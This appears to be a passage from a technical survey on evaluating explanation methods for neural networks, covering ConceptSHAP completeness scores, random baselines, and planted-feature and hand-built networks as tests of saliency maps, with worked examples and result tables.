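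Many of the 53 concepts apply to several classes. One describes an oval head with large black eyes and is important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another describes grass and is important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which the photographs often show in grassland. Inception-V3 may use the grass to recognize a rabbit, but the grass concept's high ConceptSHAP value could also come from $g$ having learned which animals often appear in grassland in the photographs.

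Yeh and colleagues trained the text classifier, a four-layer CNN, on 37,500 IMDB reviews and tested it on 12,500. Each part of a review is ten consecutive words. Four concepts gave a completeness score of 0.97. To check the concepts, they added five fragments close to one concept to the end of every test review and recorded the CNN's average score for positive sentiment, which was 0.516 without the fragments.

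| Concept: frequent words in its fragments | ConceptSHAP | Average score with the fragments added |
|---|---|---|
| 1: worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2: not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3: movies, like, love | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4: excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

This experiment is more informative about the CNN than the score of 0.97 is, because it changes the original model's input and doesn't involve $g$. All four concepts moved the output in the expected direction. However, the researchers didn't compare the fragments with those from another method, and almost any list of insults would probably lower the score for praise.

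The effects also don't follow the order of the ConceptSHAP values. Concept 2 has the highest value but moved the average by only 0.15, while concept 1 moved it by 0.41. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. That is plausible, and it means ConceptSHAP measures a concept's contribution to recovering labels, which can differ from its effect on the output. The four values should add up to the completeness score, but they sum to 0.901 instead of 0.97. This may be because the researchers used a regression to approximate the Shapley values.

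### Agreement with the labels and with the model

The completeness score counts how often the recovered answer matches the label. A faithful account of the model should match the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Take a model with 50 classes and an accuracy of 0.90, and suppose that the concept scores recover an accuracy of 0.80. Chance is 0.02, so the completeness score is

$$\frac{0.80-0.02}{0.90-0.02} = \frac{0.78}{0.88} \approx 0.89.$$

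Agreement with the model can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on where the mistakes fall, so this result does not imply 89% agreement. The table shows the two extremes for 100 photographs.

| Photographs | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 70 | 80 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the recovered answer right | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 0 | 10 |
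| Total agreement | 70 | 90 |

Even with a perfect completeness score of 1, the recovered answers could agree with this model's anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. For the film-review CNN, where chance is 0.5, a score of 0.97 means a recovered accuracy of about 0.89. The recovered answers could agree with the CNN's on as few as 79% or as many as 99% of the reviews. Actual agreement is probably near the top of that range, since both sets of answers come from the same activations, but we can't confirm this from the score.

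The score can also be higher for a concept that the model doesn't use than for one that determines all its answers. The earlier classifier detects cows from the grass and is right on 95% of the photographs, half of which show cows. Suppose that its activations also record whether there is a cow, but the later layers don't use this information. A grass concept recovers the classifier's answers exactly and scores 1. A cow concept lets $g$ recover the true labels, so its accuracy is 100% and its completeness score is $0.50/0.45 \approx 1.11$.

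Recovered accuracy may already have exceeded the model's own accuracy in practice. *GCExplainer* (2021), which explains classifiers of graphs (networks of linked points), compares completeness scores directly with the models' accuracies, and the score is higher on four of seven datasets. If the scores are plain accuracies, as this comparison implies, the concepts give the right answer for 96.7% of the examples in one dataset of online discussions and the model for 89.9%, so the two must disagree on at least 6.8% of them. The paper takes scores close to the model's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent the model's reasoning well.

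Replacing the label with the model's answer fixes part of the problem. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) interprets the score in this way and proves a simple formula for a concept $c$ and an answer $f$ that are each either −1 or 1:

$$\frac12 + \frac12\sum_{\ell\in\{-1,1\}} \big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\big|\;P(c(x)=\ell).$$

For the grass classifier, the grass concept now gets 1 and the cow concept gets 0.95. The order is right, but 0.95 is very high for a concept that plays no part in the computation. The cow concept scores this high because the formula uses only the statistical relation between the concept and the answer, and cows and grass usually occur together.

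### How much the mapping and random vectors can do

The mapping $g$ can learn a lot, so, as with leakage in L2X, it can extract an answer from features that wouldn't explain that answer to a person. In the film-review experiment, $g$ also receives four concept scores for each part of the review. If the parts advance one word at a time, a 231-word review has 222 parts and 888 scores.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addresses the same problem for probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Researchers also train the probe on a control task with randomly assigned answers, so it can succeed only by memorizing them. A good probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially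 when the activations came from a randomly initialized language model. This accuracy depends on both the activations and the probe, so subtracting it from accuracy on the real task doesn't isolate what the probe has learned.

The natural control for a completeness score is to replace the concept vectors with random ones and retrain $g$. Yeh and colleagues don't report this baseline. Their variant without the completeness term isn't a substitute, because its vectors must still stay close to groups of similar patches and may miss information that random directions would keep. If the activations of 50 animal classes form 50 tight clusters, the cluster centres differ along almost any direction, so 53 random directions are probably enough to tell most of the classes apart.

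Experiments with related models support this suspicion. A concept bottleneck model converts activations into concept scores and classifies the input from those scores alone. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the learned concepts with the same number of random projections on three image datasets. As the number of projections grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and the learned concepts were only marginally more accurate. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) also found that ordinary bottleneck models gain accuracy from meaningless concepts, and that a hierarchical design limits the gain.

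Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested an adaptation of the completeness procedure. They used a ResNet-50 with 95.6% accuracy on photographs in 101 classes. In one condition, they used the final layer's weight vectors as the concepts, one per class, and took each vector's length as the concept's importance. They then randomized the importance values, and finally the vectors as well.

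The table shows how often the recovered top class matched the model's. ICE is an earlier concept method that rebuilds the activations without training a new mapping. SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's proposed measure, adds up the concept scores weighted by their importance. Its probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probability, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Concepts | Trained mapping | ICE | SURF | SURF probability error |
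|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Own weights, random importance | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random vectors and importance | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

With the trained mapping, random vectors agree with the model on nearly every photograph, which confirms that a high score doesn't require meaningful concepts. The model's own weights score 9%, even though the projections onto them determine the class scores exactly, apart from known constants. A suitable mapping therefore exists, but the training evidently failed to find it, perhaps because it started with a high learning rate of 0.1. The score depends on how well $g$ is trained, so a low value may reflect the training more than the concepts.

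The adaptation also differs from the original. Kumar and Ahuja used a separate vector for each class and trained the mapping to reproduce the model's probabilities, whereas Yeh and colleagues used one shared set of concepts and trained the mapping on the labels. The result is a strong reason for caution about the 2019 scores, but it doesn't measure them directly.

### Measuring the model's outputs

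ICE measured agreement with the model in 2020, and some recent methods build agreement into their training. *FACE* (2025) penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities computed from the original activations and those computed from the concepts' approximation of them. This penalty is useful because a small error in the activations can still change the model's prediction. Suppose a class score is $100a_2$ and the true activations are $(1,\ 0.01)$. Approximating them as $(1,\ -0.01)$ is an error of 0.02, but it changes the score from 1 to −1.

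If the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that no class probability differs by more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ this bound is 0.1, so the top class stays the same whenever it leads by more than 0.2. The completeness score is still used alongside such measures, as in *ConSim* (2025), which calculates it together with errors in the activations and the model's outputs.

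Counting top-class matches is still a crude measure. In the middle row of the table, SURF's top class agrees with the model's 97.5% of the time even though the probabilities are almost completely wrong. Kumar and Ahuja therefore prefer to measure error over all the classes. They also object that readers see the concepts and their importance but not the mapping. Their version of $g$ has about a million learned weights, roughly five times as many as the final layer it helps to explain.

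They then applied SURF to an Inception-V3 on the same 101 classes, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Top-class agreement | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 0.226 |
| MCD, which uses several directions per concept | 89.1% | 0.327 |
| ICE | 50.3% | 0.595 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.7% | 0.754 |

ConceptSHAP scores very poorly when SURF uses its importance values as weights in a sum. Those values are shares of recovered accuracy, not weights, and ConceptSHAP relies on $g$ to combine the concepts. The low score therefore shows that someone who has only the concepts and their ConceptSHAP values can't reproduce the model's answers with a weighted sum. It doesn't show that the concepts lack information about the output.

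SURF is also biased, because it uses the same formula as a linear final layer and so always gives the model's own weights a perfect score. Passing the randomization check is therefore weak evidence that SURF ranks real methods correctly. SURF applies only to that final layer, where a linear sum can be exact. On Inception-V3, the best method depends on the metric, since the sparse autoencoder has the smaller probability error and MCD has the higher agreement.

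Interpretability measures also need random baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of sparse autoencoders at random values, and their features scored nearly as high as those of fully trained ones on an automated interpretability test. The interpretability regularizer and the students' judgements would be more convincing with a random baseline on photographs, because almost any direction may have some neighbouring photographs that look alike.

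### Unstable and overlapping concept vectors

All these scores take the concept vectors as given, but the vectors can be unreliable. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews evidence that small changes to the example photographs or the dataset can substantially change concept importance, and that adjacent layers often give inconsistent scores.

Part of this is ordinary sampling error. As *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains, a concept vector can be the perpendicular of a linear classifier's boundary, as in TCAV, or simply the average activation of the concept's examples minus that of random examples. For the difference of averages, the variance of each coordinate is

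$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{N},$$

where $n$ and $N$ are the numbers of concept and random examples, and $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_R$ are their standard deviations. Random photographs are easy to collect, but they shrink only the second term. With 30 photographs of the concept, a number that Kim and colleagues used for dumbbells, the standard error can't fall below 18% of $\sigma_C$.

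*ICON decomposition* also describes a problem that more examples don't solve, which is that a concept's score absorbs the contribution of related concepts. Suppose the grass classifier has two activations, $a_1$ for grass and $a_2$ for cows, and its class score is just $a_1$. Among photographs with cows, 95% show grass, and among those without cows, 5% do. The average activations are then $(0.95,\ 1)$ and $(0.05,\ 0)$, and the cow vector is their difference, $(0.90,\ 1)$. Moving in this direction raises $a_1$ and so raises the class score on every photograph. TCAV therefore gives the cow concept the maximum score of 1.0, although the class score doesn't depend on $a_2$.

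Repeating the calculation with new photographs from the same source doesn't expose the error, because cows and grass occur together in every sample. The examples need to show grass equally often with and without cows. If half the photographs in each set showed grass, the averages would be $(0.5,\ 1)$ and $(0.5,\ 0)$, the cow vector would be $(0,\ 1)$, and the classifier's sensitivity to it would be zero.

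## Planted features that an accurate model must use

When cows and grass nearly always appear together in photographs, we can't tell from a classifier's accuracy, however high, which of the two it uses. Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling the data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) add a feature to ordinary images or texts and change the labels so that no classifier can be accurate without using it. A classifier with high test accuracy must therefore use the added feature, so we know which part of the input a saliency map should highlight.

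### Labels that the original image can't predict

Their running example is a set of X-ray images, some of which show cancer, with a watermark as the planted feature. The procedure has three steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, without looking at the image.
2. Add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a classifier on the new images and labels, and measure its accuracy on test images prepared in the same way.

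A classifier that ignores the watermark can at best work out the original label, which matches the new one with probability $r$. If $r$ is below one half, it does better by always giving the opposite answer. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a classifier that recognizes every cancer but ignores the watermark is right only 80% of the time. One that also ignores the watermark but gets 90% of the original labels right scores $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$. If the trained classifier reaches 95%, it must be using the watermark. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, so the original image doesn't help predict them and $p^*$ is 0.5.

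A classifier could still exceed $p^*$ by luck on a small test set. The probability that it gets at least a share $p$ of $N$ images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=pN}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

For 200 test images, 95% accuracy and $p^* = 0.5$, this is about $10^{-44}$. Even with $p^* = 0.8$ it is only about $10^{-9}$.

The argument depends on test accuracy, not training accuracy, because networks can memorize shuffled training labels. Even with high test accuracy, the network may use only the first letter of the watermark, and it may respond to the rest of the image in ways that rarely change its prediction. But unlike ROAR, which retrains the network before scoring a map, this test evaluates explanations of the same network whose accuracy the experimenters measured.

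### Absence as evidence

If only positive images have a watermark, the network can recognize a negative image by the missing watermark. A faithful map of that image may then highlight pixels that look ordinary.

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A network could classify them by checking only the top edge. For a negative image, the correct map would then highlight the top edge, which has no watermark, and ignore the watermark at the bottom. Someone who expected the map to highlight the watermark would wrongly reject it.

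They therefore count every pixel that any version of the manipulation could have changed, whichever version the image received. For this joint region $F$ and pixel scores $s_i$, they calculate the share of attribution inside it:

$$\text{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

A random map would give a region covering 40% of the image about 40% of the attribution. For a nearly perfect classifier trained with $r = 0.5$, the region should receive close to 100%, however small it is.

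### One hundred bird classifiers

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of several bird species, 1,200 per species, and paired species that an earlier network had often confused, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random starting weights, each on one pair of species, with the two labels assigned to the photographs at random. The planted feature was a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of random pixels.

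Test accuracy was above 95% in 70% of the runs. On these networks, SHAP did better than the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. It put an average of 69% of its attribution on regions covering 40% of the image. An average pixel inside these regions therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside, but almost a third of the attribution went to pixels that couldn't explain the network's accuracy. No method consistently put close to 100% of its attribution inside the regions, and SHAP's performance depended strongly on the type of feature.

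The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. LIME, for example, alters an image by hiding parts of it, which can remove a watermark but is unlikely to create one, so LIME can't easily show that adding a watermark to an unmarked image would have changed the model's answer.

A faithful map may not need to score near 100%. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every such method defines importance through its own choices, such as a baseline or a set of perturbations. For example, a linear classifier could give each of 100 watermark pixels a weight of 0.1, and each of 40,000 other pixels a weight of 0.001 with a random sign. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a white watermark on a black patch adds 10 points to the score. The other contributions mostly cancel and typically add up to 0.2 points or less, so the classifier is practically perfect.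 But the absolute weights add up to 10 for the watermark and 40 for everything else, so the gradient map gives the watermark only 20% of the attribution, even though it is exactly right about the slopes.

Zhou and colleagues answer a similar concern by arguing that users mainly need to know where a model's accuracy comes from. That standard is reasonable for someone checking a model for artifacts, and the gradient map in the example is misleading by that standard. But a low score doesn't prove that a method has miscalculated the quantity it is defined to compute.

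They also tracked attribution during training. Because the labels were random, a network could improve from 50% to nearly 100% test accuracy only by using the planted feature better, so they expected the share of attribution inside the region to rise with accuracy. SHAP showed the clearest rise, and only for watermarks. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and feature.

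On the finished networks, the faithful share averaged only 69% for SHAP and was lower for the other methods. These shares are too low for early dependence on the watermark to explain a flat curve. A network with 60% accuracy could already depend on the watermark alone but have its decision threshold in the wrong place. The faithful share would then be close to 100% early on, with little room to rise.

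In another 100 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the planted feature was, for example by using watermark fonts from 7 to 15 pixels high. SHAP gave more attribution to larger watermarks, but the other combinations showed no consistent trend. This is unfortunate because people most need help with artifacts they would otherwise overlook.

A last set of 120 networks used values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird itself could also help predict the label. To decide how much attribution the planted feature should receive, the researchers divided the accuracy between the feature and the rest of the image with the Shapley value. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 with the planted feature, whether or not it also has the bird, at most $r$ with the bird alone and 0.5 with neither. The planted feature's share of the gain is then at least

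$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big]}{1 - 0.5} = 1.5 - r,$$

which is 70% for $r = 0.8$. SHAP's attribution to the watermark clearly fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but for other features even SHAP showed no such trend. This result is weaker evidence against the methods than the one for coin-flip labels, because the calculation divides accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas a saliency map describes the class score for one image.

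### "The" and "a" in beer reviews

The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles could predict the label.

Their classifier used a recurrent network rather than a CNN. The network reads the review in both directions and produces a vector $h_i$ for each word. An attention mechanism then gives each word a weight $a_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and the classifier computes the class scores from $\sum_i a_i h_i$. People often treat these weights as an explanation of which words mattered.

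The model's accuracy was above 97%, so it was clearly using the articles. Yet they received only 8.6% of its attention, slightly more than the 7.9% they would have received if attention was spread evenly over all the words. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

The architecture may explain this, because each $h_i$ also contains information about the surrounding words, so the classifier can learn about an article from the vector of the noun that follows it. The weights accurately show how the model averages its vectors, but they don't show which words supplied the information in those vectors.

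Zhou and colleagues then made the articles in the first half of each review depend on the label and chose those in the second half at random. The first model they trained put all its attention on the useful articles, but this result was unusual. Over 11 runs, the useful articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points.

Another experiment tested models that first select some words from a review and then classify it from those words alone. When the review contained only useful articles, nearly all the models selected them almost perfectly. When it also contained useless articles, some models selected those and missed useful ones.

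### Features that a model can do without

Earlier experiments planted features without changing the labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a CNN to tell birds from dogs. The CNN was right 97% of the time on backgrounds without animals, which is good evidence that it had learned to use the background. The researchers then compared saliency maps with a mask that highlighted only the background. This comparison assumes that the CNN didn't use the animals.

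The animals predict the label as well as the backgrounds do, so the CNN could use either or both. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on animals alone, on backgrounds alone and on the two together. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be correct. The background mask also has a dog-shaped hole, so a map that matches the mask could mean that the network uses the dog's outline.

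The results also depend heavily on the mask. Adebayo and colleagues used a second mask that weighted the background by the scores the same method gave it when no animal was present. VarGrad's similarity was 0.075 with the plain mask, the second lowest of 15 methods, and 0.98 with the weighted mask, the highest. Scoring with the weighted mask partly compares a method with itself, so a consistent method can score well even if it is wrong both times.

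*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reuses this design, training a model with a similar planted correlation to check its own tests of fidelity. In one example, an image of an aeroplane against a blue sky, IG highlights both the aeroplane and the sky, while a smoothed and squared version of IG highlights the sky. If the model uses both, the IG map is more faithful.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a benchmark that is partly sound. Yang and Kim pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, using every combination equally often, and trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Since knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene, the scene network must use the scene to be accurate. Likewise, the object network must use the object. Their test accuracies were 94.0%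 and 91.1%, compared with 10% for guessing. A faithful method should therefore usually give the object more importance in the object network than in the scene network. TCAV and Grad-CAM showed this contrast most clearly, while Guided Backpropagation's results hardly differed between the two networks.

The rest of BAM relies on weaker assumptions. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every bamboo forest image and into the images of a varying number of other scene classes. They expected the dog to matter less to the network as it appeared in more classes. But the forest is still visible, so a network can always identify it without the dog. When they removed the dog, accuracy on bamboo forests fell by 14 to 21 points if the dog had appeared in one to six of the ten classes, and by at most 2 points if it had appeared in seven or more. The drops fall into two groups rather than shrinking gradually,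 and even with the larger drops the network classified at least 75% of the forests correctly.

In another test, Yang and Kim alter a picture of a dog until adding it to an image barely changes the network's output, then penalize methods that highlight the dog. This can penalize a faithful map, because the effects of the dog's features can cancel out. For example, if $S = x_1 - x_2$, changing the input from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ leaves $S$ at 0, but IG correctly attributes 1 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so the map would show the 1 without the −1 that cancels it.

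A planted feature can also contain more than the network needs. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the edge shapes, but it got only one right when shown only the central shapes. They conclude that it had ignored the centre, so a mask marking both shapes as used would have been wrong.

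This 100% is training accuracy on two images, so it is weak evidence of how often larger networks ignore planted features. Zhang and colleagues use the example to argue that designed data can't guarantee which features a network uses, and they extend this criticism to the work of Zhou and colleagues. The criticism is only partly right about that work. With label reassignment, accuracy above $p^*$ still proves that the network uses something in the planted region. Requiring a map to highlight the whole region would be a mistake, but the attribution share doesn't require that.

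### Building the network by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by setting the weights themselves. In their main example, a network receives an image with patches of several colours and has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. It recognizes whole numbers with ReLUs:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

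For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, while $I_i(x)$ is 1 only if $x$ equals $i$, so $I_5$ gives 0 for 4, 1 for 5 and 0 for 6. A pixel matches a colour if its red, green and blue values all match, which the network checks with $\text{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally and the background has no effect, so the correct map follows from the design.

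Each method was scored on how much of its attribution fell on relevant pixels and how many of the relevant pixels it found. IG passed when its baseline was the actual background colour, a very dark grey (20 in each channel), and failed when the baseline was black. This makes the usual black baseline hard to justify for ordinary photographs, which have no single correct background colour. A version of SHAP for neural networks found the relevant pixels but often confused pixels that supported the answer with pixels that counted against it. LIME's success depended on how it divided the image into segments.

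Zhang and colleagues also used the design to check the tests that rank explanation methods. In one version, the network ignores colours it wasn't built for, and in another it responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might respond to grey patches. They ranked the methods by insertion, deletion and a test that removes random groups of pixels, then compared each ranking with the one based on the correct maps.

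| Test | Rank correlation if the network ignores unfamiliar colours | Rank correlation if it responds to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Removing random groups | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made every test less reliable and made the insertion test's ranking useless. This evidence is more direct than experiments on ordinary networks can provide, because the correct ranking here doesn't depend on another disputed measure. The insertion test did poorly even without the model's unpredictable responses to unfamiliar inputs, so those inputs aren't its only problem.

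Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. The number detector $I_5$, for example, rises linearly from 0 at 4 to 1 at 5, then falls linearly to 0 at 6. This creates a corner at 5, where there is no single slope and the gradient depends on a software convention. Every pixel with a target colour sits on such a corner. This is rare in trained networks and could put gradient methods at a disadvantage.

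*ShapBPT* (2026) takes the idea further and replaces the classifier with a formula. Its output is the share of the object's pixels that remain visible:

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|},$$

where $S$ is the set of visible pixels and $G$ is the object. The paper adds this test because a trained model may recognize an object from only some of its parts. On 574 ImageNet photographs, its own method, which adapts its segments to the image, beat the alternative at every computing budget. But the formula rewards any method whose segments follow the object's outline, and real classifiers needn't depend on the whole object. The test also has to leave out Grad-CAM and similar methods, because the formula has no feature maps.

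### Regions that can't influence the answer

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele keep the trained weights but change the connections. They arrange four ImageNet photographs in a square and pass each one separately through the convolutional layers of a VGG-11 or ResNet-18. The score for a class then depends only on the photograph assigned to it, so any attribution to the other three is certainly wrong, whatever the network has learned. The method of Zhou and colleagues can instead prove that a network does use a region.

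To catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only the top left photograph could affect the score, because it gives each feature map a single weight, its average gradient over all positions. For example, if the class is "dog", a feature map might be 1 at both dogs and 0 elsewhere, with a gradient of 1 at the top left dog and 0 elsewhere. With one position for each of the four photographs, the average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both dogs a value of 0.25.

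The gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation scored almost perfectly, because the gradient at a disconnected photograph is zero. Guided Backpropagation's maps on Inception-V3 barely changed when all the weights were random, so its success here shows that the test is easy for such methods. Rao and colleagues also point out that the test doesn't measure whether the attribution within the connected photograph is correct. For example, a method that highlighted only the grass beside the dog would get a perfect score.

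Grad-CAM's failure also needs cautious interpretation, because in an ordinary network both dogs would contribute to the class score and the same map could be reasonable. The shared weight is a weakness, but it does the most harm in a network built to treat two similar regions differently.

### A trial run on another model

People need explanations of the networks they actually use, not these test networks. For example, a hospital needs to know which features its cancer classifier uses, but a classifier trained on watermarked images with random labels may compute something very different. Random labels make the medical features useless, whereas the hospital's classifier may combine dozens of them.

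Zhou and colleagues present their method as a "dry run". Before explaining the real model, a developer trains models that must use a known feature and checks whether the explanation method finds it. Yang and Kim similarly argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones. Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. If a method misses a watermark that determines every label, a developer has a good reason not to rely on it to find watermarks in the hospital's data. But a method that finds the watermark could still miss a weak signal that the real model combines with others.

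An explanation method's success with one planted feature doesn't show that it will respond to others. SHAP responded to watermarks as expected in several experiments but not to the other manipulations, even though the architecture and the photographs were the same. A developer who tried only watermarks would have learned little about how SHAP responds to blurred edges. A trial is therefore most useful when the planted feature resembles the artifact the developer suspects, and it can't cover artifacts nobody has thought of.

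### Artifacts that nobody suspects

In practice, an Inception-V3 model trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and ask whether explanations would reveal such a signal to someone who didn't know about it.

In one study, researchers planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They measured the network's reliance on the signal directly, rather than inferring it from accuracy, by adding the signal to images that the network hadn't assigned to that class and counting how many switched to it. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and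 class. This is a strong check because it changes only the signal, which the network has seen in training.

The methods often highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network didn't. The table shows the SSIM between the maps of tagged dog photographs and a mask that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
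|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| IG | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Given these figures, someone who saw the tag highlighted could hardly tell which network they had. No method reliably revealed the blurred background. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it gave fewer false positives, but it also missed the blur.

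SSIM may exaggerate the similarity. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found that maps of pure noise had an SSIM score of 0.965 for simple drawn shapes, when a perfect map scores 1. They propose training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network relies on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each for the final test. Using saliency maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with about 51% using random maps.

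The maps therefore contained information about the signal that people might not be able to see. But although the signal was new to the user, the classifier had been trained on maps of networks with the same planted signal. Someone with one network and an unknown artifact does not have such a training set.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Among those who hadn't been warned about planted signals, a classifier that relied on one got a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject it. Among those who had been warned, only the group shown TCAV scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

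A developer who has been warned about a hospital tag can measure the network's reliance on it directly, without an explanation method, by pasting the tag onto other images and counting how many of the network's answers change. Explanations would be most valuable for finding signals that nobody has thought to test this way, but people in these experiments couldn't use explanations to find any.

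## Text CNNs: exact filter contributions and human judgement

A network built by hand has a known correct explanation, but nobody would use it to classify film reviews. A small text CNN has a partly known one after ordinary training. Kim's network has a single linear layer after pooling, so the score of class $k$ is

$$S_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\,\hat c_j,$$

where $\hat c_j$ is the value that filter $j$ keeps after max pooling, $W_{kj}$ is the weight that class $k$ gives to it, and $b_k$ is a constant. Each $\hat c_j$ comes from one n-gram. We can therefore list all 300 terms, name the words behind each one and check that the terms and the constant add up to the score. This takes no baseline, no sampling and no altered inputs.

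### Contribution and effect of removal

Suppose one filter detects criticism. In one review, it gives "not good" a value of 2.0 and its next-highest n-gram, "too slow", a value of 1.8. Max pooling keeps the 2.0, so with a weight of $w$ the phrase "not good" contributes $2.0w$ to the score for "negative". If we delete the phrase, max pooling keeps the 1.8 from "too slow" instead, and the score drops by only $0.2w$. (This assumes that no other filter responds to the phrase and that the deletion doesn't create a new n-gram with a higher value.) The Shapley value averages the phrase's contribution over both orders of adding the two phrases, and it differs from both of these figures.

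| Quantity | "not good" | "too slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | $2.0w$ | 0 |
| Fall in the score after deletion | $0.2w$ | 0 |
| Shapley value | $1.1w$ | $0.9w$ |

Every entry is exact. The contribution shows where the score came from, while the effect of deletion shows how an edit would change it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the response to removal and the sum of the attributions among several "inequivalent" ways to measure faithfulness.

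The choice can change a ranking. If another phrase contributes $1.5w$ through a filter with no runner-up, deleting it lowers the score by the full $1.5w$. An explanation that ranks this phrase first then does better on a deletion test, although "not good" contributed more.

### What the filters respond to

A list of 300 exact terms is hard to read, and the n-gram that produced a term doesn't show what the filter generally detects. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) examined the filters of small text CNNs trained to classify reviews of films, electronic products and businesses as positive or negative.

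Max pooling selects an n-gram for every filter, even if none in the text matches the filter well. In one favourable product review, it selected "looking and offers" for a negative-class filter. To separate such accidental matches from informative ones, the researchers gave each filter a threshold, the lowest value above which the filter's class matched the network's prediction at least 75% of the time. On film reviews, setting pooled values below the thresholds to zero discarded about 44% of them, and the network's performance improved slightly.

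Dropping the accidental n-grams makes an explanation much shorter but less exact, because the original network adds their values to its class scores. Jacovi and colleagues report how well the trimmed network predicts the labels, but not how often its predictions match the original network's.

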